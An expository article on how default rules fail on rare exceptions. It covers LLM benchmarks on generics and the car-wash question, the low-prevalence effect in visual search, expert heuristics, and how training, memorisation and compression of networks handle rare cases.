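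The models were also less likely to agree after an example that supported the statement, such as "owls fly", or one that had nothing to do with it. After an irrelevant example, four of the seven models agreed with everyday statements less than half the time. Neither kind of example contradicts the statement, so some of the drop must have another cause. Perhaps the models treated a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

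*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) describes a much broader test of 28 models on 20 patterns of inference, including the Tweety case, the Nixon diamond and Lifschitz's blocks. Each pattern had 20 versions about familiar things and 20 about invented kinds such as "zarpies", where a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about birds. Models had to answer yes or no, so guessing would score 50%.

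Claude 3 Opus scored highest, at 96.5%, on the 15 patterns the researchers considered uncontroversial, and five models scored above 92%. Seven scored close to chance and three scored far below it. Answers about invented kinds closely matched those about familiar ones, which suggests the models were responding to the form of the argument.

Asking models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Among those that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. Llama 2 Chat 70B lost about 42 points, while one version of GPT-4o gained 17. In a sample of the wrong answers, the researchers found models treating exceptions as counterexamples, requiring deductive proof, or rejecting a default because it wasn't true often enough. Some models reasoned sensibly and then gave a final answer that contradicted their reasoning.

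Many models also failed to distinguish "cats are cute" from "all cats are cute". If cats are cute and Chuck is a cat, it is reasonable to infer that Chuck is cute, but the conclusion doesn't follow deductively. The 28 models correctly accepted default inferences of this form 80% of the time. But when asked whether the conclusion followed deductively, they wrongly said yes about 75% of the time, about as often as they correctly said yes when the premise was "all cats are cute". Some may simply have tended to say yes.

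The same comparison is less informative for patterns that include an exception. "All birds fly", "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety doesn't fly" are contradictory. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, including that Tweety flies, so the researchers counted "yes" as correct, and the models scored 7%. Most people without training in logic would probably say "no" too.

A high score on the main test also means only that a model agrees with the experts, and the experts' answer isn't always the best one. One supposedly uncontroversial pattern goes from "adults have driving licences" and "Mary doesn't have one" to "Mary isn't an adult". In a town with 100 children and 800 adults, 80% of whom have licences, 160 of the 260 people without a licence are adults. The inference would be wrong more often than right, and logicians do disagree about whether defaults should run backwards like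 this. Nor does a high score make a model humanlike, since Elio and Pelletier's students gave the textbook answer to the block problems less than 60% of the time. (They could answer freely, however, and the models could say only yes or no.)

All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken called for tests of newer ones. The harm from step-by-step reasoning is the result most likely to be out of date, because the researchers asked these models to reason in steps, whereas developers have since trained models specifically for extended thinking.

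A more recent benchmark, *DERELAB* (2026), builds on the same block problems but presents the facts over a conversation. The model is first told that heavy blocks are normally on the table and that block A is heavy, so it should conclude that A is on the table. It may later be told that A is not on the table, or only that A is an exception to the rule. This comes closer to how people learn of exceptions, because the model has to withdraw a conclusion it has already reached. But the model is still told outright about the exception, which makes the task easier than noticing one that nobody has mentioned.

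## Why a rule that is right on average can fail where it matters

A guest can reasonably sit on any of a hotel's 1,000 chairs without inspecting it, even if one of them has a hidden crack. The manager's decision is different because she is responsible for all 1,000. Suppose a collapse would cost the hotel £1,000 and sending a sound chair to the workshop would cost £1. She could treat every chair as sound and be right about 999 of them. Or she could have a porter tap the legs, which catches 90% of cracked chairs but also flags 1% of sound ones.

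On average, the porter misses 0.1 cracked chairs and flags 9.99 sound ones. He makes about ten times as many mistakes as the rule, but his mistakes cost only $0.1 \times 1{,}000 + 9.99 \times 1 \approx 110$ pounds.

| Policy | Correct on sound chairs | Correct on the cracked chair | Overall accuracy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every chair | 100% | 0% | 99.9% | £1,000 |
| Tap the legs | 99% | 90% | 99.0% | £110 |
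| Send every chair to the workshop | 0% | 100% | 0.1% | £999 |

Passing every chair and sending every chair to the workshop cost almost the same, although one policy is 99.9% accurate and the other 0.1%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts a collapse and a wasted trip to the workshop as one mistake each. (The table leaves out the porter's time. By the same reasoning as the visitor's break-even calculation, tapping is worthwhile if it costs less than about 89p a chair.)

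The manager could instead compare the policies by their worst-case accuracy, which is their accuracy on whichever group of chairs they handle worse. This is 0% for passing every chair and 90% for tapping. But worst-case accuracy ignores costs too. A more nervous porter who caught 91% of cracks and flagged 9% of sound chairs would have a better worst case, and he would cost the hotel about £180.

### Four ways a good record can mislead

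Exceptions are rare in anyone's experience. Suppose a porter has sat on 1,000 different chairs without a collapse. If one chair in 1,000 collapses, he had a 37% chance of seeing no collapses, and if one in 100,000 does, he had a 99% chance. His experience therefore barely helps him distinguish between the two risks, even though one is a hundred times greater than the other.

Mistakes about exceptions can also do far more harm than the average mistake. A night clerk who assumes burnt toast whenever the fire alarm sounds may be right 999 times in 1,000, but if he stays in bed every time, he will sleep through the one fire. Getting up every time would avoid this and take about 83 hours in total for the false alarms, at five minutes each.

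The cases that reach a person may not be a random sample. Hotel guests who hear a chair creak tend to swap it, and the staff put the rejected chairs in a storeroom. If the hotel's one cracked chair is among the 20 there, a waiter who fetches an extra chair for a banquet has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. The rule that a chair will hold a person's weight is still right for about 99.9% of the hotel's chairs, but for only 95% of the chairs he chooses from.

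Finally, a rule can become riskier when conditions change. If the hotel turns up its heating and the dry air weakens the glue, 20 chairs in 1,000 might become unsafe. The rule's accuracy would fall only from 99.9% to 98%, but the expected loss from following it would rise from £1,000 to £20,000.

### The expert and the rock

Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) applies this problem to experts. In one example, a security guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night. The noises always turn out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. Similarly, a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing misses two or three serious illnesses in her career, though her other patients remember her as reassuring.

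Alexander complains that such experts waste money and create false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that an emerging disease won't become a pandemic may consult several experts, hear them all agree, and become 99.999% sure. If the experts were only repeating the rule she already knew, she has learned nothing and should have stayed at 99.9%.

He also suggests how institutions come to select such people. In his story, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and a queen employs vulcanologists to warn her. Some study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly rely on a rock with the words "The volcano is not erupting" written on it. If an honest vulcanologist has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm each year, about a third of them will raise at least one in a 40-year career. Only about 4% of the rock's followers will miss an eruption in the same time.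 A queen who promotes whoever has made the fewest mistakes will eventually employ only followers of the rock. In the story, nobody warns her when the volcano erupts, and everyone dies.

### When the rock is the best adviser

The blogger thezvi, in *Rock is Strong*, replied that following the rule may be the right policy. Alexander's weatherman never predicts hurricanes. His rivals do, and their warnings lead merchants to cancel voyages. But if there is only a 2% chance of a hurricane even after a warning, cancelling may do more harm than sailing, in which case the town is better off with the weatherman who never gives warnings.

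If the workshop were in another town and each false alarm cost £100, the hotel would lose about £1,099 on average by tapping the chairs, compared with £1,000 by passing every chair. Even if the porter's time is free, this check is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 11 times as much as a false alarm.

thezvi also argues that these experts do more than the rock could. Robbers may stay away because they can see a guard, and he would get up if he heard glass breaking. The doctor might see 160,000 patients in her career, and if she misses two cancers that someone could have treated, that is one in 80,000. Against this, she spares a great many healthy people tests and treatment they don't need.

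This answers the claim that such experts are useless, but it depends heavily on the figures. A former lifeguard commenting on the reply estimated that someone was drowning in about one of every 100,000 glances at the pool. A lifeguard who was right only 99.9% of the time would be a disaster. The reply is weaker against the charge of false confidence. thezvi thinks people should notice that the experts agree with a well-known rule and discount their agreement. That is good advice, but a patient can't easily tell whether her doctor has thought about her case.

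An employer has a better chance of catching a porter who skips the checks, because real checking produces false alarms. A porter who taps all 1,000 chairs should flag about 11, and the chance that he flags none is about 1 in 230,000. If he reports that every chair is fine, he almost certainly hasn't tapped them. For the same reason, thezvi suggests that the queen should become suspicious after too many years without a warning. She could also have someone dump something strange-smelling beside the volcano now and then to see who reports it.

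Alexander's fictional interviewer always hires from the best colleges, but thezvi thinks that rule itself would fail. The good graduates of those colleges have other offers, so the people still looking for work would include many whom other employers had turned down. The rule could therefore be wrong about the graduates who apply even if it is right about graduates in general.

### Searching for what is hardly ever there

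Alexander's guard decides to stop checking, but people who are still trying to find something also miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported it in a laboratory task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the searches and 30% of targets that appeared in 1%.

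It also seems to affect experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of the women screened in that period had the disease. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing that they were in a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed the first time.

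The two conditions differed in setting as well as prevalence, since one took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that a fairer comparison is hardly possible because doctors would notice if half of their patients suddenly had cancer.

People miss rarer targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players screen airport baggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

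*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many misses happen because people get used to answering quickly, and that they miss far fewer targets when they can correct their answers. This habit probably explains some misses in simple laboratory tasks, but it is a less convincing explanation for those on the mammograms, which radiologists reported on in their usual way.

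### Seeing less, or demanding more evidence

A searcher could start to miss more targets for two reasons. She could become worse at telling targets from everything else, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or she could see just as well but demand more evidence before saying "present", which is a change in her criterion. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large change in criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger changes, possibly because journals have published too few weak results, so the true effect could be smaller than this estimate.

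Demanding more evidence for something rare is often sensible. Suppose a target is present with probability $p$, a miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$. A searcher who wants to keep her expected loss low should say "present" when what she sees is more likely with a target than without one by a factor of at least

$$\frac{(1-p)\,F}{p\,M}$$

If targets are present half the time and both mistakes are equally bad, this factor is 1. If only one case in 1,000 has a target, it is 999, so she should need overwhelming evidence. But if a miss is also 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the hotel, the factor falls to 0.999. A porter looking for one cracked chair in 1,000 should therefore need about as much evidence to flag a chair as he would if half the chairs were cracked and both mistakes were equally bad. If he allows for how rare cracks are but not for the harm a missed one can do,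 he will flag too few chairs.

Radiologists may face a similar problem. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists flagged 20% of healthy women's mammograms in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though the difference could be due to chance. If the study's rates held for 1,000 women, four of them with cancer, radiologists reading as they did in the laboratory would find about 0.7 more cancers than in the clinic and raise about 70 more false alarms. That would be an improvement only if missing a cancer is at least 97 times as bad as a false alarm.

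Feedback seems to strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger change in criterion when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Someone who hears "correct" each time she says nothing is there soon learns to expect nothing. Few real screeners get such prompt feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the problem.

### What reduces the misses

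Most attempts to fix the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembles the target eliminated the effect, but a baggage screener who did this would flag something in every bag.

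Wolfe's group tried seven remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they made people more willing to say "present".

Becker and colleagues tried scattering such trials through the task instead. They asked 102 students to look for a T among L-shaped figures, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 extra displays with feedback. Some students saw the extra displays in a single burst, with a T in half of them, while others saw them scattered through the task, with a T in all of them. The two arrangements helped about equally. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, but people rarely report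 a T that isn't there, so the rate may not stay as low for blurred shapes in a suitcase.

A second experiment had two possible targets, a T and an O. The extra trials helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often. This matters for airports, where many countries require software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If the letter experiments are a good guide, projected guns will help screeners find guns but help much less with a weapon unlike any in the software's library.

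Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal. In the hotel, the manager could pay the porter a bonus for each crack he finds, so that his losses from missing one would be closer to hers.

### Training on average error

Learned systems can neglect exceptions for a similar reason. Developers usually train a network to minimize its average error, as the engineer did with her photographs of chairs. In a training set of 1,000 chairs with one cracked, the cracked chair has a thousandth of the weight in that average. Reducing the error by 0.001 on every sound chair lowers the average as much as reducing it by 0.999 on the cracked one.

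Suppose the photographs show no sign of the crack, so the network has to give every chair the same probability of being cracked. With the usual measure of error, the best answer is 0.1%. If the developers count the cracked chair's error 1,000 times, the best answer becomes $1{,}000/1{,}999$, or just over 50%. The network still can't distinguish the cracked chair from the others, because reweighting makes rare cases matter more during training but doesn't add information that the examples lack.

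Developers can also train for the worst case. If $L_g(w)$ is the average error on group $g$ of a network with weights $w$, they look for

$$\min_w \max_g L_g(w)$$

which means improving whichever group is doing worst. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 that this may achieve little by itself. A large network can fit all its training examples almost perfectly, including the rare ones, so no group looks neglected during training. It makes its mistakes on new members of the rare groups. The method worked much better once they regularised the networks more strongly.

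### The cow on the beach

A network may make such mistakes because it has learned the wrong cue. In 2018, Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona described image-recognition software that identified cows in pastures but could miss a cow on a beach. Robert Geirhos and colleagues later called this "shortcut learning", in which a network relies on a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions.

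Suppose 999 of 1,000 photographs of cows show grass, and no photographs of camels do. The rule "grass means cow" is then right about 99.9% of the cows and all the camels, and green is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. Training on more photographs from the same farms won't correct the rule, and testing on them won't reveal it, because the grass is there too. A tester has to separate the animal from its background, just as tests with altered questions separate a familiar wording from the problem it usually goes with.

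The visitor also takes a shortcut when she judges a chair's strength by its shape. Her shortcut is safer than recognizing a cow by its surroundings, because chair makers have a reason to make chairs strong enough to sit on, whereas cows stay off beaches only because farmers fence them in.

### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Other exceptions follow no rule that a network could learn from the rest of its examples. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2019 that a learner has to memorise such exceptions to be as accurate as possible, even if this looks like overfitting.

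Feldman's argument concerns data with a "long tail", in which many unusual types are each rare but together make up a substantial share. Suppose 80% of chairs are of ordinary designs, and the other 20% consist of 200 unusual designs, each accounting for one chair in 1,000. The strength of each unusual design is impossible to guess from the others. In a training set of 1,000 chairs, about 74 of these designs will appear exactly once. A learner that dismisses single examples as flukes will have to guess about those designs, which make up 7.4% of all future chairs. One that memorises them can get them right. (Another 74 or so won't appear in the training set at all, and neither learner can do anything about those.)

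Some single examples are flukes, such as a chair with the wrong label, and the learner usually can't tell these from the useful ones. But memorising a fluke does little harm if nothing like it comes up again, while ignoring a useful example causes an error whenever that design reappears. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the idea on image classifiers and found that removing the most heavily memorised photographs from the training set reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random.

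Simple rules such as take-the-best and the tester's shared average do well with small samples because they ignore details that may be accidental. But when there is a long tail of rare cases, some of those details are the only available evidence about an exception.

### What compression removes

If a network stores rare cases separately, compressing it might damage its handling of those cases first. Developers compress networks so that they use less computing power, either by pruning, which sets many of the weights to zero, or by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely.

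Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of an image classifier at each of several levels of pruning. Removing 90% of the weights reduced average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But the change was uneven. Of the 1,000 categories of image, 637 did significantly better or worse than the overall drop would predict, and the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains. Quantisation was milder, with 58 to 144 categories affected. (About 50 would pass this statistical test by chance, so the mildest form may have had almost no uneven effect.)

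They then looked for images that the pruned copies usually labelled differently from the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these were about a tenth of the test images. Even unpruned networks labelled only 40% of a sample of them correctly. The 85 people who examined such images judged that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. But 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. The damage from pruning therefore falls partly on knowledge of unusual cases and partly on memorised errors.

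Recent work on medical images supports the point about rare cases. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned networks that classify chest X-rays and skin lesions. In the X-ray set, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest condition had 88. With all four pruning methods, performance generally fell earlier and further on rarer conditions. They suggest that a network represents common diseases in several overlapping ways and rare ones in only a few, so pruning is more likely to remove something a rare disease depends on. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

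For language models, the evidence is mixed. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, 2026) compressed three models with eight or nine billion weights in 11 different ways and asked them about well-known and obscure things. The compressed models were still more accurate on the well-known things. But on one of two sets of questions, they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on the obscure things, the opposite of what the image studies suggest. The pattern was less consistent on the other set.

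One possible explanation is that a model gets some obscure questions right by guessing. If it has no information about a minor public figure, "politician" is a reasonable guess at the person's occupation. Compression may leave such guesses intact, in which case a correct answer reflects a surviving default rather than memory of a rare fact. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found the more familiar pattern, in which obscure knowledge about particular people and characters declined more steeply than broad subject knowledge when developers removed weights, though the gap was modest under quantisation.

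Average scores can hide more than errors on rare facts. *UniComp* (2026) reports that one pruned model kept about 84% of its performance on tests of knowledge but only 40% on reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that one model's overall preference for gender stereotypes hardly changed because it rose by about 6 percentage points for men and fell by about 4 for women. Even under mild compression, 22% to 35% of the correct answers on the first set of questions became wrong, and the models were often still fairly confident in the wrong answers.

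## When familiar cues mislead language models

In February 2026, a question for chatbots spread across social media. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the dirty car at home. *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reports that ChatGPT warned one user that driving might get the car dirty on the way. When a Taiwanese internet personality tried the question, Gemini told him to drive and asked whether he was planning to wash the car by telekinesis, but ChatGPT again recommended walking.

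A short distance is usually a good reason to walk. Someone going 50 metres to a café or post office arrives just as soon on foot and doesn't have to park. The default fails here because the car must be at the destination for the errand to succeed. The question doesn't mention this, so the reader has to infer it from the purpose of the trip. That makes the defeater harder to notice than in the textbook problems about Tweety, where someone says that he is a penguin.

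### How models and people answered

In February 2026, Wunderlich asked 53 models the car wash question ten times each for Opper, a company that sells access to models. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports the results. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only five chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 33 never did, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all the Llama and Mistral models. The other 15 varied between runs. GPT-5, for example, was right seven times out of ten.

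Most of the wrong answers were about saving fuel and time. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

The polling company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. Some people probably pressed a button without reading the question, but that could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of respondents chose at random, so the short distance probably misled some people too.

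Perplexity's Sonar model answered "drive" in a preliminary run, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten further runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking each time. So a correct answer doesn't show that a model took the car into account.

Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of 50 models, recorded 49 votes, 36 of them for walking. One of the votes for walking came from GLM 5, which had answered "drive" in eight of its ten earlier runs.

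### How much the need for the car counts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much weight models give to the need for the car. They used seven models whose weights anyone can download: four sizes of Qwen3, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They didn't let the models write an answer. Instead, they calculated how probable each model made the words "walk" and "drive" as its final answer, and combined the two in a score:

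$$s = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means that the model prefers walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds in favour of walking by about 2.7.

They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. A model that treated the car as a requirement would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. None of the seven models followed this pattern for that reason. In all of them, the score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee, but from a lower starting point:

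$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a roughly constant negative number, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First prefers driving for coffee at | First prefers driving to car wash at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
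| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Needing the car shifted the models' preferences toward driving, but only as a longer distance would. Qwen3-32B began to prefer driving at 2 km for a trip to the car wash, compared with 5 km for a trip to get coffee. At 50 or 100 metres, it preferred walking too strongly for the need for the car to change its answer.

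GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models whose score favoured driving for all six wordings of the car-wash question. The need for the car shifted its score by about −2.5, no more than it shifted Qwen3-32B's (−2.9). GPT-OSS-120B got the answer right because its score barely favoured walking to begin with, even for coffee 10 metres away.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern for trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop. But their method measures a model's inclination before it has written any reasoning. By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking even to a coffee shop 100 km away. GPT-OSS-120B looks reliable here, but it recommended walking in nine of its ten runs in Wunderlich's test, where it had to give a reason. The curves are good evidence that these models traded off distance against the need for the car, but they don't predict very well what a model will tell a user.

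### Testing with pairs of questions

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash to get a car washed, a model might answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because driving is usually a safe answer to such questions. Asking the model about a trip to buy a gift card at the car wash as well distinguishes these reasons, because only a model whose answer depends on the errand should switch to "walk".

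Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of this kind. Both versions in a pair offer the same two choices, but a small edit to one removes an unstated requirement, which the researchers call a constraint. In one pair, they replaced "couch" with "lamp", so the object was no longer too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best choice for each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed.

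The researchers measured a model's selectivity, which is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is the probability that it makes the choice that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ is the probability that it makes the same choice when the constraint has been removed. A model that always says "drive" has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, so its selectivity is 0, although it gets every question of the original kind right. A perfectly selective model scores 1.

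They tested ten models in July 2026, asking each question seven times. These are the results for seven of them and for the human raters:

| | Constraint applies ($p_A$) | Constraint removed ($p_R$) | Selectivity ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
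| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the raters, but the differences between the raters and the top four models are all well within the margin of error. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep. The top four models were therefore about as selective as people on these questions, and the other six were less selective.

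All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly every time the constraint applied, so an ordinary test would rank it first. But in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually made the same cautious choice after the edit, and it came fourth for selectivity. Its correct answers in those 19 pairs are no evidence that it was responding to the constraint. (They don't prove that it wasn't, since a model could notice that a couch is too heavy to carry and also think that a lamp is easier to move by car.)

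Graders can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers. When they told it which constraint the scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong. It made no mistakes when they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply.

Like accuracy in the hotel example, selectivity doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to have a car washed has to go back for it. DeepSeek R1 missed the constraint 3.6% of the time and applied it needlessly 12.1% of the time, compared with 0% and 18.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the constraint applies to half of a user's questions, Opus does less harm when a miss is more than about 1.75 times as bad as a needless precaution. If it applies to only a tenth of them,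 a miss has to be more than about 16 times as bad.

The models still did worst on the type of question that started the discussion. In 16 of the pairs, the constraint was that an object had to be at the destination. When it applied, the ten models gave answers that met it 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other type of constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

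Li and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave an earlier set of 500 questions to 14 models. On 19 of its scenarios, which came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the misleading cue became weaker, for instance when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres.

### Prompts that seemed to cure the error

Several people have tried to fix the car-wash error by changing the instructions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a car wash 100 metres away, with 20 runs for each set of instructions. With no instructions, the model never said "drive". It said "drive" in 17 runs when Jo told it to act as an expert adviser and use STAR, a method for answering interview questions by setting out the situation, task, action and result in order. When Jo instead gave the adviser details about the user, including the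 model of the car and where it was parked (in the driveway), it said "drive" in only six runs.

Jo thinks STAR helped because it made the model write down the purpose of the trip before choosing. In all 17 successful runs, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there. Once the model had written that the car had to get there, "drive" became a more likely answer.

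This benefit could disappear in a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the same short instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which then said "drive" in all 100 runs. But when STAR was part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another. The longer prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, which encouraged it to give its answer first. One reply began by recommending walking, then went through the four steps and correctly worked out that the car had to be there.

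In both studies, driving was always the right answer. A prompt that made the model answer "drive" every time would have scored 100%, so we can't tell from the results whether STAR made the model more selective.

Li and colleagues tested other prompts on their pairs, asking four models to think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt reliably improved selectivity, with DeepSeek R1's score rising by 0.04 when it was asked to break down the goal. A fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that the main resource or place was unavailable, reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. The prompt hardly changed the model's answers when the constraint applied, so a test without pairs would not have shown the drop.

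Listing the necessary conditions raised the share of the earlier 500 questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs from 66% to 75%. But on the pairs, GPT-5.4's selectivity fell by 0.04 with the same prompt, though a drop of that size could be due to chance. Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the 500 questions also rose, because it improved on questions where the constraint had been removed. On questions where a constraint applied, its score fell from 67% to 57%.

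GPT-5.4's gain on the 500 questions is harder to dismiss, because it improved both where the constraint applied and where it didn't. Li and colleagues accept that the two sets of questions differ in too many ways to say why the results disagree. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 was already right 92% of the time when the constraint applied, which left little room for improvement. But nearly all its errors were in the 16 pairs of the car-wash type, where it was right less than half the time and no prompt raised its accuracy by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

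The test format may also have weakened the prompts. Li and colleagues asked for the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that hadn't already reasoned about the question might choose before listing any conditions. Answering in that order also seemed to cause trouble in Jo's second study. The order would matter less for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it replies and had both the only reliable gain and the largest loss. No one seems to have tested Jo's STAR prompt on pairs of questions, so we don't yet know whether it makes models more selective.

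### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Other models have made mistakes like that of Jo's model, which recommended walking and then explained why the car had to be there. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 requests for help with impossible tasks, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water. The requests included many numbers, which could prompt the models to start calculating. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and refused to plan as though the task were possible.

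The July 2026 study covers some newer models than the other studies. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 55% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 46%. GLM-5.1 passed 27% of the time, and in another 44% of cases it detected the problem but still complied with the request.

Wu and colleagues then asked models about the relevant facts without the surrounding task, found that the models could often supply them, and concluded that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it. The evidence is convincing for the cases they examined, in which the model had already noticed the problem, but weaker for cases in which a model never mentioned it.

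These pass rates are also weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed and then selected the ones that worked best. All the tasks were impossible, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would object to a feasible task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on Li and colleagues' pairs, passed only 14% of the time here. The difficulty of the requests probably explains part of the difference. But the pairs also offered the right choice as one of two options, while a model given an impossible task had to raise the objection itself. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and none of these tests covers their successors.

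### Riddles without a trick

Riddles provide another kind of familiar cue. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in 30 riddles so that the trick was no longer needed. In the new version of this one, the cowboy rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday is the day after Sunday.

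This June 2026 study tested both versions on nine models, ten times each, and on 100 adults, who each answered six questions. Extended thinking was off for all the models.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
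| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

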